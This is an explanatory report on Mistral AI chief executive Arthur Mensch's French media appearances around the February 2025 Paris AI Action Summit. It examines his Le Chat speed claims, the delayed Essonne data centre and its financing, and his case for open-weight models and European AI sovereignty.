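# Arthur Mensch in the French media around the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

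## Who was Arthur Mensch in February 2025, and where did he speak?

Arthur Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In February 2025 he was 32 and his company was less than two years old. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting, at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. In the days around it, Mensch spoke to French television and newspapers and appeared on national radio. He promoted a phone app, announced a data centre and played down warnings of catastrophe. He also argued for models that others can download and run, and for European sovereignty in AI, meaning Europe's ability to run and control the AI it depends on without a foreign supplier's permission.

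### The researcher and his company

Mensch grew up just west of Paris and studied at the École Polytechnique, one of France's most selective engineering schools. From 2015 to 2018 he did a doctorate on statistical methods for very large collections of functional MRI scans, at Inria, the national computing research institute, and NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre. "I'm a scientist by training," he told McKinsey in a 2024 interview, *Creating a European AI unicorn*. After a research post at the École normale supérieure, he joined the Paris office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in late 2020. His work there included language models. He stayed for nearly three years and would later present the company as one of his rivals.

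Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two French researchers from Meta, according to *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, a profile by Rojas (2025) for the news agency AFP. The company had well-connected supporters from the start. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the health insurer Alan, had begun lobbying scientists and investors in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He took a two-page proposal for a state-backed AI non-profit to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, according to a Bloomberg article of 27 January (Fortune, 2025). After he teamed up with Mensch and the two Meta researchers, the group dropped the non-profit idea and founded a business. Samuelian-Werve and Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs under President Emmanuel Macron, became advisers and major shareholders.

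Investors put in a little over €1 billion in three rounds: €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December and €600 million in June 2024. *Arthur Mensch*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Niel among the first-round investors, which matters for the radio interview described below. The third round valued the company at about €5.8 billion, a figure from Bloomberg's reporting that Berthelot and Lacqua (2025) repeated in January 2025 in *French AI champion Mistral isn’t for sale, CEO Mensch says*.

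The consultancy KPMG counted Mistral's €600 million round as the largest of any French technology firm in 2024, but it was small by American standards. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, more than Mistral's entire valuation, and was itself valued at $157 billion, about 26 times as much as Mistral. Anthropic, another American developer, was negotiating funding at a valuation of $60 billion. Mistral had around 100 people in its Paris offices and other offices in Britain, California and Singapore. It was not yet profitable and had never published its revenue or its number of customers.

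Opinions of Mistral's models varied. Mensch told the Financial Times in Davos in January 2025 that the company had come close to the state of the art with a hundredth of its American competitors' computing power. Bloomberg reported the same month that most observers saw its models as an "also-ran" next to Meta's, and that venture capitalists thought Mistral a likely takeover target. Mensch told Bloomberg Television on 21 January that the company was "not for sale" and was working towards a stock-market listing. Mistral had few European competitors left. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had given up building large language models in September 2024, and British contenders had faded too.

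The French state had become both a promoter and a customer of Mistral. Macron called the company an example of "French genius". The armed forces ministry announced a partnership with it on 20 January 2025, and France Travail, the public employment agency, signed another in the week before the summit. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French think-tank IFRI, told RFI that France had also wanted to protect "this French nugget" while the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its law regulating AI. Mensch had sat on the government's committee on generative AI since September 2023 and had testified before the Senate in May 2024. So when he spoke about European policy in February 2025, he had a large commercial stake in it and had played some part in shaping it.

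Still, few French people knew him. *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI, cette start-up française qui rivalise avec les géants* (M.D., 2025), an explainer on TF1's news website, described the company as still unknown to the general public and twice called its chief executive Alexandre instead of Arthur. He was a guest on TF1 two days later.

Mensch's obscurity was partly a choice. Paul Murphy of Lightspeed, one of Mistral's investors, told Bloomberg that Samuelian-Werve had advised Mensch to ignore investors who wanted him to take outside speaking engagements. Samuelian-Werve conceded that when a closely watched company says very little, it "makes people start to tell stories", and promised many announcements in the coming weeks. The app, the data centre and the interviews followed within a fortnight. The timing suggests a campaign planned around the summit.

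### What an open-weight model is

Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A language model is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers tune on huge quantities of text until the model produces useful answers. Some companies keep these numbers on their own servers, and customers send questions to the model over the internet. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and adapt it, under licence terms that vary by model. The developer does not see what users type into such a copy and cannot switch it off.

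Mensch made his commercial case to AFP in January 2025, before the interviews discussed here. He said customers can install the models on their own infrastructure, with "significantly improved data governance" compared with American suppliers.

He and most journalists call this "open source". Strictly, that term requires more, such as free use and enough information to rebuild the system, including details of the training data. Rojas described Mistral's approach as giving access to "programming code", which is a little misleading, since the code that runs a model is fairly short and the value is in the weights. Mistral published some models openly and sold access to others, although Mensch speaks of openness as the company's principle.

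### The summit

The Paris summit was the third in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of companies discussed catastrophic risks from AI. The second was in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris summit, co-chaired by Macron and the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, was far bigger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The organisers changed the name and gave priority to investment, adoption and economic opportunity, while safety shared the rest of the programme with jobs and the environment. An international scientific report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley, came out on 29 January and was due for discussion under one strand of the agenda, "trust in AI".

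Money dominated the opening. On the evening before the summit Macron announced on the television channel France 2 that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion (€485 billion) American data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had unveiled in January. Relative to population the comparison roughly holds, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. But both totals were promises, and most of the French one came from abroad or might have done. Piquard (2025), in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, broke down the main pledges for Le Monde:

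- The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus, to be the largest in Europe.
- Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, promised €20 billion by 2030.
- Iliad, Niel's telecoms group, promised €3 billion, of which €2.5 billion would go to its data centres.
- Mistral promised "several billion" for a data centre of its own in Essonne, south of Paris.

The Emirati and Brookfield pledges made up between 46% and 64% of the total, depending on which end of the Emirati range is used. Of Brookfield's €20 billion, €15 billion was for data centres and the rest for related infrastructure such as energy generation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to spend 20 billion on France's AI infrastructure* (2025). Piquard added that such large sums were hard to reconcile with "frugal" AI, another of the summit's themes, and that there were already disputes over local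 electricity grids around Paris and Marseille. The European Commission announced its own €200 billion initiative. A group of more than 60 European companies, led by the venture firm General Catalyst, spoke of a further €150 billion over five years. General Catalyst had also led Mistral's 2024 funding round.

A company like Mistral uses data centres to train its models and to run them. During training, the model predicts the next word across enormous amounts of text, and software adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. The developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, and then pays for inference each time a customer asks a question.

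The balance between the two was shifting as the summit opened. *Jusqu'où ira l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Larousserie and Six, 2025), published in Le Monde on 3 February, explained the change with an example. To count the keystrokes needed to type every number from 1 to 500, a newer "reasoning" model works in steps: nine one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, so 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392. Writing out the steps improves the answer but lengthens inference, so better answers now require more computing power for each question. Gaël Varoquaux, who had co-supervised Mensch's doctorate, told the newspaper that he doubted very large models were useful for many practical tasks. Mistral had done well with small models that run on a laptop or phone, but it too now wanted a data centre worth billions.

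Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had done too little about the risks.

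### The appearances

Mensch's best-documented interview is the one on TF1 on Sunday 9 February, the same day that Macron was on France 2. AFP reported it, and Malay Mail's *French AI startup Mistral to invest several billion in first data centre* (2025) carried the AFP text. It contains two short quotations from the interview, one on the cost of the data centre and one on Mistral's wish to "control the whole value chain, from the computer to the software". AFP, which translated them into English, was also Mistral's business partner, having agreed in January that Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, would draw on its articles. Nothing suggests that the partnership affected the report, but two short quotations are limited evidence of what Mensch said in an entire television interview.

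Mensch told Le Parisien that Mistral's data centre would open "in the next few months" and cost several billion euros, according to Capacity Media's *Europe's OpenAI rival Mistral to build billion-euro data centre in Paris*. The trade publication doesn't date the interview, but the data centre was announced in the days just before the summit. Mensch also spoke at the summit. French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* has a photograph of him there and quotes him as saying, "Our goal is to be a global market leader."

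The only source for the radio interview is a schedule. *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025), published by the public broadcaster Radio France on 6 February, announces a day of programmes on AI on its station France Inter and lists Mensch among the guests for 10 February.

| Date (2025) | Outlet | Format | Subjects | Surviving source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Mistral | Product launch, not an interview | Le Chat phone app | M.D., 7 February |
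| Around the eve of the summit, exact day unknown | Le Parisien | Remarks to the newspaper | Cost and opening date of the Essonne data centre | Capacity Media, second-hand |
| 9 February | TF1 | Television interview | Data centre; control of the "value chain" | Malay Mail, carrying AFP |
| 10 February, 8.20 am | France Inter | Scheduled radio interview, with Xavier Niel | Content not recovered | Radio France, programme of 6 February |
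| During the summit, exact day unknown | AI Action Summit | Public appearance | Content not recovered | French Tech Journal, photograph and caption |

The list is probably incomplete. La Tribune Dimanche also covered Mistral's investment that weekend, and Mensch may well have spoken to BFM, LCI, franceinfo, Les Echos or Le Figaro.

The France Inter interview is the most frustrating gap, because it would have given Mensch both time and an audience. The 8.20 conversation with Nicolas Demorand and Léa Salamé is the main interview of the station's morning show, which averaged 4,954,000 listeners a day over the 2024–25 season, according to Radio France's *Audiences Médiamétrie* (2025). A brief search turned up no recording, broadcast page or press account, so what Mensch said there, if the interview went ahead as planned, remains unknown. The station had paired him with Niel, an early investor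 in Mistral who had just announced €3 billion of AI spending through Iliad. Niel also owned shares in Le Monde, as Piquard disclosed in that newspaper's report on the pledges. With one of Mensch's backers as the other guest, any challenge to Mistral's case would have had to come from the presenters.

France Inter had scheduled a long interview with Amodei for its early-evening programme that day, live from the Grand Palais. Amodei, who heads a competitor of Mensch's company, has warned for years that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Mensch, who was on the radio that morning, was inclined to dismiss that danger.

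## What did he announce, and what became of it?

In the week of the summit, Mensch promoted a phone app that anyone could download and a data centre that had not yet opened.

### Le Chat and its thousand words a second

Mistral released Le Chat for iPhones and Android phones on 6 February 2025, a year after it launched on the web. The same update added Flux Ultra, an image-generation model from the German company Black Forest Labs, and a tool that lets the chatbot write and run code to analyse data. The Decoder listed four new price plans: a free one, Pro at $14.99 a month, Team at $24.99 per user and Enterprise at a negotiated price. OpenAI charged $20 a month for its basic ChatGPT subscription.

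Mistral emphasized the app's speed. Its new Flash Answers mode could write up to 1,000 words per second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral adds major updates to its AI assistant* (2025), and the company said no other chat assistant was faster. Neither of the two quotations AFP took from Mensch's TF1 interview is about the app.

The app's speed came from the computers of Cerebras, a Californian chip maker. Willison (2025), in *Cerebras brings instant inference to Mistral Le Chat*, quoted a Cerebras statement that it was running Mistral Large 2 for the app at over 1,100 tokens per second. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Mistral Large 2 was then Mistral's flagship model, with 123 billion parameters.

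A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the computer normally has to read all the parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 2 takes up 246 gigabytes, so writing 1,100 tokens per second this way would mean reading about 270 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the period, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. A server with eight of them could write roughly 110 tokens per second for a single user. Faster processors wouldn't raise that rate, because most of the time is spent reading from memory.

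Cerebras avoids this by putting the memory on the processor, where reading it is far quicker. Willison (2024) noted in *Cerebras Inference* that the company's chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 2 would need at least six of these chips.

The hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. In August 2024 Cerebras advertised 450 tokens per second on a model with 70 billion parameters, and six months later it was running a much larger one more than twice as fast. Better software probably accounts for the rest. In one common technique, speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model then checks them all at once.

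An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, by a common rule of thumb, so 1,100 tokens per second is about 825 words per second. Reaching 1,000 words per second would take about 1,330 tokens per second. French usually takes more tokens per word, so Mistral's home audience would get fewer words per second. The qualifiers "up to" and "over" make both companies' figures inexact, but Mistral seems to have rounded up by about a fifth.

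Evertiq quoted Cerebras as also saying that Le Chat was ten times faster than popular rivals, including ChatGPT 4o, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek R1. If so, a 500-word answer would take about 0.6 seconds instead of six. People read about four words per second, so someone asking for a recipe would gain only a shorter wait at the start. The gain is bigger for long code, or for models that write pages of reasoning before they answer.

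Mistral's speed claim was broadly sound, though the comparison with DeepSeek R1 was a little unfair, since R1 is a reasoning model and takes longer by design. The speed came from Cerebras's chips, which were running Mistral's existing model from July 2024. Faster chips do not make a model more capable or its answers more likely to be right, so the speed did not show that observers were wrong to think Mistral's models had fallen behind.

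The app still had a very good launch in France. On 9 February Macron told viewers of France 2 to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT, an unusual endorsement of a private company's product by a head of state. Le Chat became the top free iPhone app in the French App Store, and about two weeks after the launch Mistral told Le Parisien that it had passed one million downloads. There is no good way to separate the app's own appeal from the effects of the president's recommendation and the publicity around the summit.

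OpenAI said the same month that 400 million people used ChatGPT every week. Many people who download a new app open it only once, so the gap in weekly users was probably wider than 400 to one.

Mistral did not become a consumer company. In May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that Mistral's business with the general public was "not significant" and that consumer chatbots were not really its concern (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Its customers were companies and public bodies, and he was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year.

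Mistral has also dropped the name Le Chat. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) still described Le Chat and Mistral Vibe, a coding tool, as separate services. By August, when Mistral published *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, its website offered the chat product as Vibe.

### What Mistral would own in Essonne

Mensch's larger promise, made on TF1 and to Le Parisien, was "several billion euros" for a first data centre that would be running "in the next few months". It was part of his aim to control everything "from the computer to the software". Capacity Media reported that Mistral described the site as a home base for its research.

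Until then Mistral had trained its models on computers it rented from Microsoft and Google, according to *Vive la révolution* (2025), a feature from the trade publication DCD that the Italian site BeBeez reprinted. Renting is a sensible way for a young company to start, but a training run needs thousands of chips at once, and they have to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Mensch told the inquiry in 2026 that Mistral needed tens of megawatts for training. A company renting that much capacity has to find it free in one block for months, at a price the provider sets, whereas owning a cluster lets it decide what to run and when.

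Owning chips also changes the economics of selling AI models' answers. Mensch told the deputies that, as a rule of thumb, one gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in about $20 billion a year from customers. On those figures the operator keeps half the revenue as gross margin, which Mensch said pays for research and training. But the operator earns that margin only if customers keep the machines busy. Chips also age quickly, and the owner still has to repay the loan if they sit idle or become outdated.

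Mistral leases space in the building from its owner, Eclairion, a French data-centre operator. The site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, a commune of about 3,000 people some 40 kilometres south of Paris. DCD reported that the investment firm HPC Group owns Eclairion and that another investor, Tikehau Capital, had put in €160 million by early 2025.

A DCD reporter who visited the site in April 2025 found four large steel platforms, all empty. Mistral was to take two of them and put its computers in 66 containers. Each container would draw 600 kilowatts, for a total of about 40 megawatts. The power would come through two substations run by Enedis, which operates most of France's local electricity grid. Mistral would use all the electricity then available at the site but only half the space.

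The deal dated from the summer of 2024, months before Mensch went on television. The French government had earlier approached data-centre companies to keep Mistral's computing in France. Charles Huot, Eclairion's head of development, told DCD that no one else in the country could find 40 megawatts in 2025.

It is less clear who was to own the chips under the original plan. In March 2025 Fluidstack, a London cloud company, announced that it and Eclairion would deliver Mistral's cluster that year. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) gives the planned size as 18,000 graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. DCD instead named Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary of Niel's group Iliad, as the supplier of the same number of chips. By DCD's account, then, Niel, the investor whom France Inter had booked alongside Mensch, also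 stood to supply Mensch's data centre.

Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Fluidstack had left the project as it turned to expanding in the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026).

At the end of that month Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy chips itself. This brought it closer to owning "the computer" than it had been at the time of the TF1 interview a year earlier. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral buys and connects servers but leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners, and he acknowledged that it could not yet offer a fully integrated service. His phrase on TF1 is still literally accurate, since the chain he described starts with the computer and not with the building around it. But a viewer who heard "our first data centre" would probably have pictured Mistral owning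 the building too.

### A year late

The opening date slipped several times. When DCD visited in April 2025, Mistral was aiming for that summer. By September, *Vive la révolution* gave the end of the year. The next firm date came with the loan, when BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026), another DCD reprint, reported that operations would start by the end of June 2026. That is about 16 months after Mensch had spoken of "the next few months".

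Mistral also now planned to use 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips instead of 18,000 GB200s. DCD inferred that the project had been delayed, and neither Mistral nor Eclairion seems to have explained why. Building work may have contributed. During the April visit, workers were digging out tarmac under a platform because the transformers for Mistral's chips were 30 centimetres taller than older ones.

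Mistral does not appear to have published the site's opening date, and accounts from 2026 conflict. On 12 May Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral owned the largest computing cluster in France and was training its next models in the country. Later that month W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) referred to an "existing" 40-megawatt training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Yet around June NVIDIA wrote that Mistral was still building its 44-megawatt centre there, and that a first deployment of 18,000 GB200s was already running, without saying where. In September Forkast described the Bruyères site as running on the 13,800 newer chips, but the 18,000 older ones as still on order.

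| Date | Source | Chips | Power | Status or expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Le Parisien, in Capacity Media | no figure | no figure | "in the next few months" |
| March 2025 | insideHPC | 18,000 | 40 MW | during 2025, in phases |
| April 2025 | DCD's visit, in BeBeez | 18,000 GB200 | 40 MW | summer 2025 |
| September 2025 | DCD's feature, in BeBeez | 18,000 GB200 | 40 MW | before the end of 2025 |
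| 30 March 2026 | DCD on the loan, in BeBeez | 13,800 GB300 | 44 MW | by the end of June 2026 |
| 29 May 2026 | W.Media | no figure | 40 MW | already in existence |
| About June 2026 | NVIDIA | no figure for this site | 44 MW | under construction |
| September 2026 | Forkast | 13,800 GB300 | 44 MW | running |

Mensch's sworn statement, the best evidence here, suggests that Mistral had a large cluster running somewhere in France by May 2026. The GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel probably started up between June and September. Even on the most generous reading of these sources, the site opened many months later than Mensch had said.

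### What the loan paid for

*Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (Laurent, 2026) reported that the loan was worth €722 million. Seven banks provided it, most of them French and one, Bpifrance, owned by the state. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, called it Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of GPU infrastructure. In such a loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's own assets and income for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company.

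The $830 million loan comes to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 chips. This is not the price of a chip, because according to Linklaters the loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance. It is also not the full cost of running one, because the building belongs to Eclairion. Gide, Mistral's law firm, wrote that the loan would "contribute to" buying the chips, so Mistral may also have put in its own money.

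The 44 megawatts work out at about 3.2 kilowatts for each of the 13,800 chips. Mensch told the inquiry that a GPU takes about two kilowatts, which would make 27.6 megawatts for the chips covered by the loan. Cooling, networking and spare capacity could account for some of the other 16 megawatts. Part of it may also be for different machines, since heise online's *European AI Autonomy* reported that the new chips would raise Mistral's installed capacity to 44 megawatts, which implies that Mistral already had some capacity.

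Mensch's figure of "several billion euros" for Essonne looks high for this site on its own, unless he was including later extensions or the 18,000 older chips. The loan alone is well under one billion. His rule of thumb of $50 billion per gigawatt puts the full cost over five years at roughly $1.4 billion based on the number of chips, at two kilowatts each, or $2.2 billion based on the site's 44 megawatts. At the loan's exchange rate, that is €1.2 billion to €1.9 billion.

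Mistral will not use all of the capacity for its own research. Gide said Mistral would make computing power at Bruyères-le-Châtel available to Nvidia, which supplies the project's chips and owns shares in Mistral, and is therefore also a customer. Having Nvidia as a customer may well have reassured the banks.

### Les Ulis, Sweden and the gigawatt

The promise looks modest if it covers everything Mistral has planned since. BeBeez (2026) reported that the company signed a deal in February 2026 to lease a facility from the Swedish operator EcoDataCenter, and SiliconANGLE put the project's cost at $1.2 billion. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had a 25-megawatt cluster in Sweden. If that is the same project, it costs $48 million per megawatt, very close to his rule of thumb.

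In May 2026 Mistral announced another site at Les Ulis, which is in Essonne, like Bruyères-le-Châtel. The 10-megawatt site is for inference, which does not need a huge number of chips in one place. Mistral planned to open it in the second half of the year as part of a €4 billion programme, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*. Mistral probably does not own the building here either. A few days later the American company Digital Realty said it would host a 10-megawatt Mistral cluster on its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*).

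Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. Its centres in Bruyères-le-Châtel, Les Ulis and Sweden add up to 79 megawatts. Mensch told the inquiry about a further 80-megawatt centre planned in France for 2027, which would bring the total to 159. The target is within reach if there are no further delays, but the first site opened late and with different suppliers.

Mistral now also rents out computing capacity. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud will be able to use Mistral's French data centres, Dastin reported for Reuters. Before it had its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, Mistral rented capacity from Azure. The companies did not publish the terms, so it is hard to know how much capacity Mistral will keep for itself.

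Mistral's next goal is one gigawatt of capacity, about 23 times that of Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mensch gave the inquiry a target date of 2029, but by the end of that month the company was giving 2030. By his figures, a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by Samsung, and much of it will go into data centres, according to Euronews (2026). The whole round is about 7% of the $50 billion. Mistral is asking large European companies to cover part of the rest by committing to buy computing capacity years in advance.

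## Why did he argue for open models and European control?

Companies will commit to buying European computing capacity years ahead only if they see a reason to prefer a European supplier. The surviving French coverage from February 2025 contains little of Mensch's reasoning on this and more about his and Mistral's goals. On TF1 on 9 February, he spoke of controlling "the whole value chain" (AFP's translation, carried by Malay Mail). The same day, Piquard reported in Le Monde that Mistral was proclaiming its "volonté d'assurer son indépendance" (wish to secure its independence).

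He gave a fuller reason outside the French press. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO* (2025) reported that on 12 February, the day after the summit, he told the Visionaries Unplugged conference in Paris that Europe should invest in "owning and operating the infrastructure". Otherwise, he said, the money would go back to American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that rent out computing power. The rest of his argument comes from interviews with American media and his sworn testimony to the National Assembly in May 2026, so it helps explain his thinking but does not show what French viewers heard that week.

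Mensch tends to present open models and European ownership as one cause, but a French company can sell a closed model and a Chinese company can give away an open one.

### What a customer gets from open weights

Customers can run and adapt an open-weight model privately. They can also test it at length, but nobody can tell from the weights what data it was trained on. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, noted that Mistral, like almost every other open-weight company, doesn't publish its training data.

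Mensch also argued that openness helps small developers. When one company publishes a model and explains how it works, others can build on it without paying for the same failed experiments. *Mistral AI to launch models surpassing DeepSeek, leveraging open source* (2025), an Investing.com report on an interview he gave the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, describes this as how smaller firms stay competitive. Openness does help them, but large companies read the same papers and have more computing power to apply them.

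Openness also helps Mistral directly. Mensch told Goldman it had been "a great advantage" in hiring, because scientists want to contribute to their field. In May 2026 he told the deputies that releasing models was a way to decentralise the market and displace established players, according to the Assemblée nationale transcript. Mistral loses less than OpenAI when good models become free, because it has few sales to protect.

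### Prices, access and revenue

Mensch worried that a few suppliers would lock in customers and then charge more. He told the deputies that AI companies spend heavily at the start because they can raise prices and margins once they have captured supply and demand. That would be as true of Mistral as of OpenAI, so European ownership doesn't prevent it. Open weights help because competing hosts can run the same model.

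In July 2026 he added that closed providers gain "immense leverage" by seeing their customers' internal information. He suggested that these providers were learning from it and targeting their most successful customers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Mistral CEO* that Mensch offered no evidence that providers choose their targets this way, and that his argument also promoted Mistral's products.

He told the deputies that electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of producing AI output. He concluded that if Europe supplies only the power, 90% of the value will go elsewhere. He had made the same argument at Visionaries Unplugged, but without a figure.

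His estimate of the total at stake is much shakier. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and he expected all of Europe to do the same within three or four years, for about €1 trillion a year. The arithmetic is reasonable, since pay accounts for roughly half of the European Union's €18 trillion economy, but the estimate assumes that hospitals and builders will soon spend as much on AI, relative to payroll, as an AI company does, which is its weak point. Later in the hearing he multiplied €10,000 a year by 400 million people and got €8 trillion, more than two-fifths of the EU's economic output. The correct product is €4 trillion, and 400 million is most of the EU's population, including children.

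### An employment agency's choice

Suppose a French employment agency wants a model to summarise jobseekers' files. (The example is hypothetical, though the real agency, France Travail, signed a partnership with Mistral just before the summit.) The agency could rent a closed American model, run an open-weight model on its own machines, or pay a European host to run one.

| Risk | Closed model rented from an American company | Open-weight model on the agency's machines | Open-weight model rented from a European host |
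|---|---|---|---|
| Files leave the agency | Yes | No | Yes, but they can stay in Europe |
| Supplier or its government cuts access | Service stops | Model keeps running | Agency can move to another host |
| Supplier raises prices | Agency pays or changes model | Little effect on machines it owns | Agency can move to another host |
| Chip exports stop | Little direct effect | Old machines work, replacements don't arrive | Same problem, for the host |
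| Developer stops releasing models | Agency may lose the model | Model ages | Model ages |
| Summaries contain errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Running its own machines could cost the agency much more than paying per token. Mensch told the deputies that one of Mistral's models cost €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written, and that €10,000 a year rents half a GPU. At those prices, a summary that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost €0.0045. A whole GPU, at €20,000 a year, costs as much as 4.4 million summaries, and a large model may need eight GPUs. An agency with fewer files to summarize would pay extra to keep control.

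So the European host may be the best choice for many buyers. They don't need to own hardware, and being able to take the model elsewhere limits what the host can charge. But ownership of the host matters too. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, told the inquiry that a local legal entity was not enough to make a cloud sovereign if foreigners controlled the company or the data was subject to American law. She mentioned the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

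### DeepSeek helped the argument and hurt the company

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. Its models performed about as well as the best from OpenAI and Google at a fraction of the cost and with far fewer Nvidia chips, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch*. Anyone could download R1's weights.

Mensch had been saying for some time that a company with little computing power could come close to its American rivals. DeepSeek was by far the best evidence for this, though its own figures were open to doubt. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the think-tank IFRI, Pajot (2025) saw DeepSeek's model as a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. He still thought it cast doubt on an economic model based only on the race for computing power, and he recommended that Europe pursue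 open innovation.

DeepSeek's R1 was bad news for Mistral's business. Mistral had been the obvious choice for customers who wanted a capable open-weight model, and now a stronger one was free. Sifted's *Mistral CEO rules out IPO for now, doubles down on open-source* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had raised doubts about whether companies that build AI models were viable. French Tech Journal wrote during the summit of "mounting skepticism" that Mistral could compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek.

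The employment agency could run DeepSeek's model on its own machines without sending files to China or paying Mistral, so Mensch needed other reasons for customers to buy European. In the 2026 hearing, he said that imported models carry the choices and biases of the Americans or Chinese who made them. Xavier Niel had made a similar argument at Visionaries Unplugged, where he said he did not want European children relying on models built under other rules. Such bias matters a lot for a chatbot that answers questions about history, and probably less for one that shortens a CV. Mensch told the deputies that the problem did not directly concern Mistral, because it did little business with the general public.

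His other answer was to build better models. He told the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that "very strong models" were coming soon and could outperform DeepSeek's latest. Seventeen months later, the Fortune profile *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) still placed Mistral's models behind those of the leading American companies and some Chinese ones.

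### How open, and how European, was Mistral?

In February 2025 Mistral was only partly following Mensch's advice. It had released several closed models and sold them through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Goldman reported that critics saw this as abandoning its principles. Mistral Large 2, the model behind Le Chat, was available to download and free for research and other non-commercial uses, but companies had to pay for commercial use. On 6 February, Loeve of Reuters relayed Mistral's description of Le Chat as "open source", although the app was a hosted service that sent users' questions to computers they did not control.

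Mensch defended the policy to Goldman in March 2025. "It's as open as you can be," he said, adding that the company kept some trade secrets. He contrasted Meta's licences with Apache 2.0, which covers many of Mistral's models and allows commercial use and modification with very few conditions. The comparison with Meta is fair, but "as open as you can be" is wrong, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, was already publishing the training data for its models. Mistral had a good commercial reason not to go that far, which is a simpler defence of the policy.

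Mistral's foreign dependencies were at least as awkward. The company used Nvidia chips, as well as Cerebras chips to make Le Chat fast. It had distribution deals with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, according to an AFP article that Fortune carried in January 2025. The more customers reached Mistral through an American cloud, the more revenue stayed with the large cloud providers Mensch was complaining about.

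American investors were another worry. In August 2025 Chikirou (2025), a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked the government in a written question how it would protect France's strategic interests in AI. The inquiry's rapporteur later asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral. He answered that the company meant to stay independent and that American venture-capital firms held less than 30% of its capital. He said he would gladly have taken European ones, "but there weren't any". His figure seems to leave out corporate shareholders such as Nvidia.

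In his opening statement to the deputies, Mensch asked whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on outsiders, and answered "obviously no". He wanted them to think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation. Europe has nothing to bargain with unless it makes and exports some digital services instead of importing them all. This goal is more modest than controlling the whole value chain, and easier to defend. Depending on Nvidia is also less dangerous than depending on a rented model, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, perhaps for several years, while a rented model can stop working the same day.

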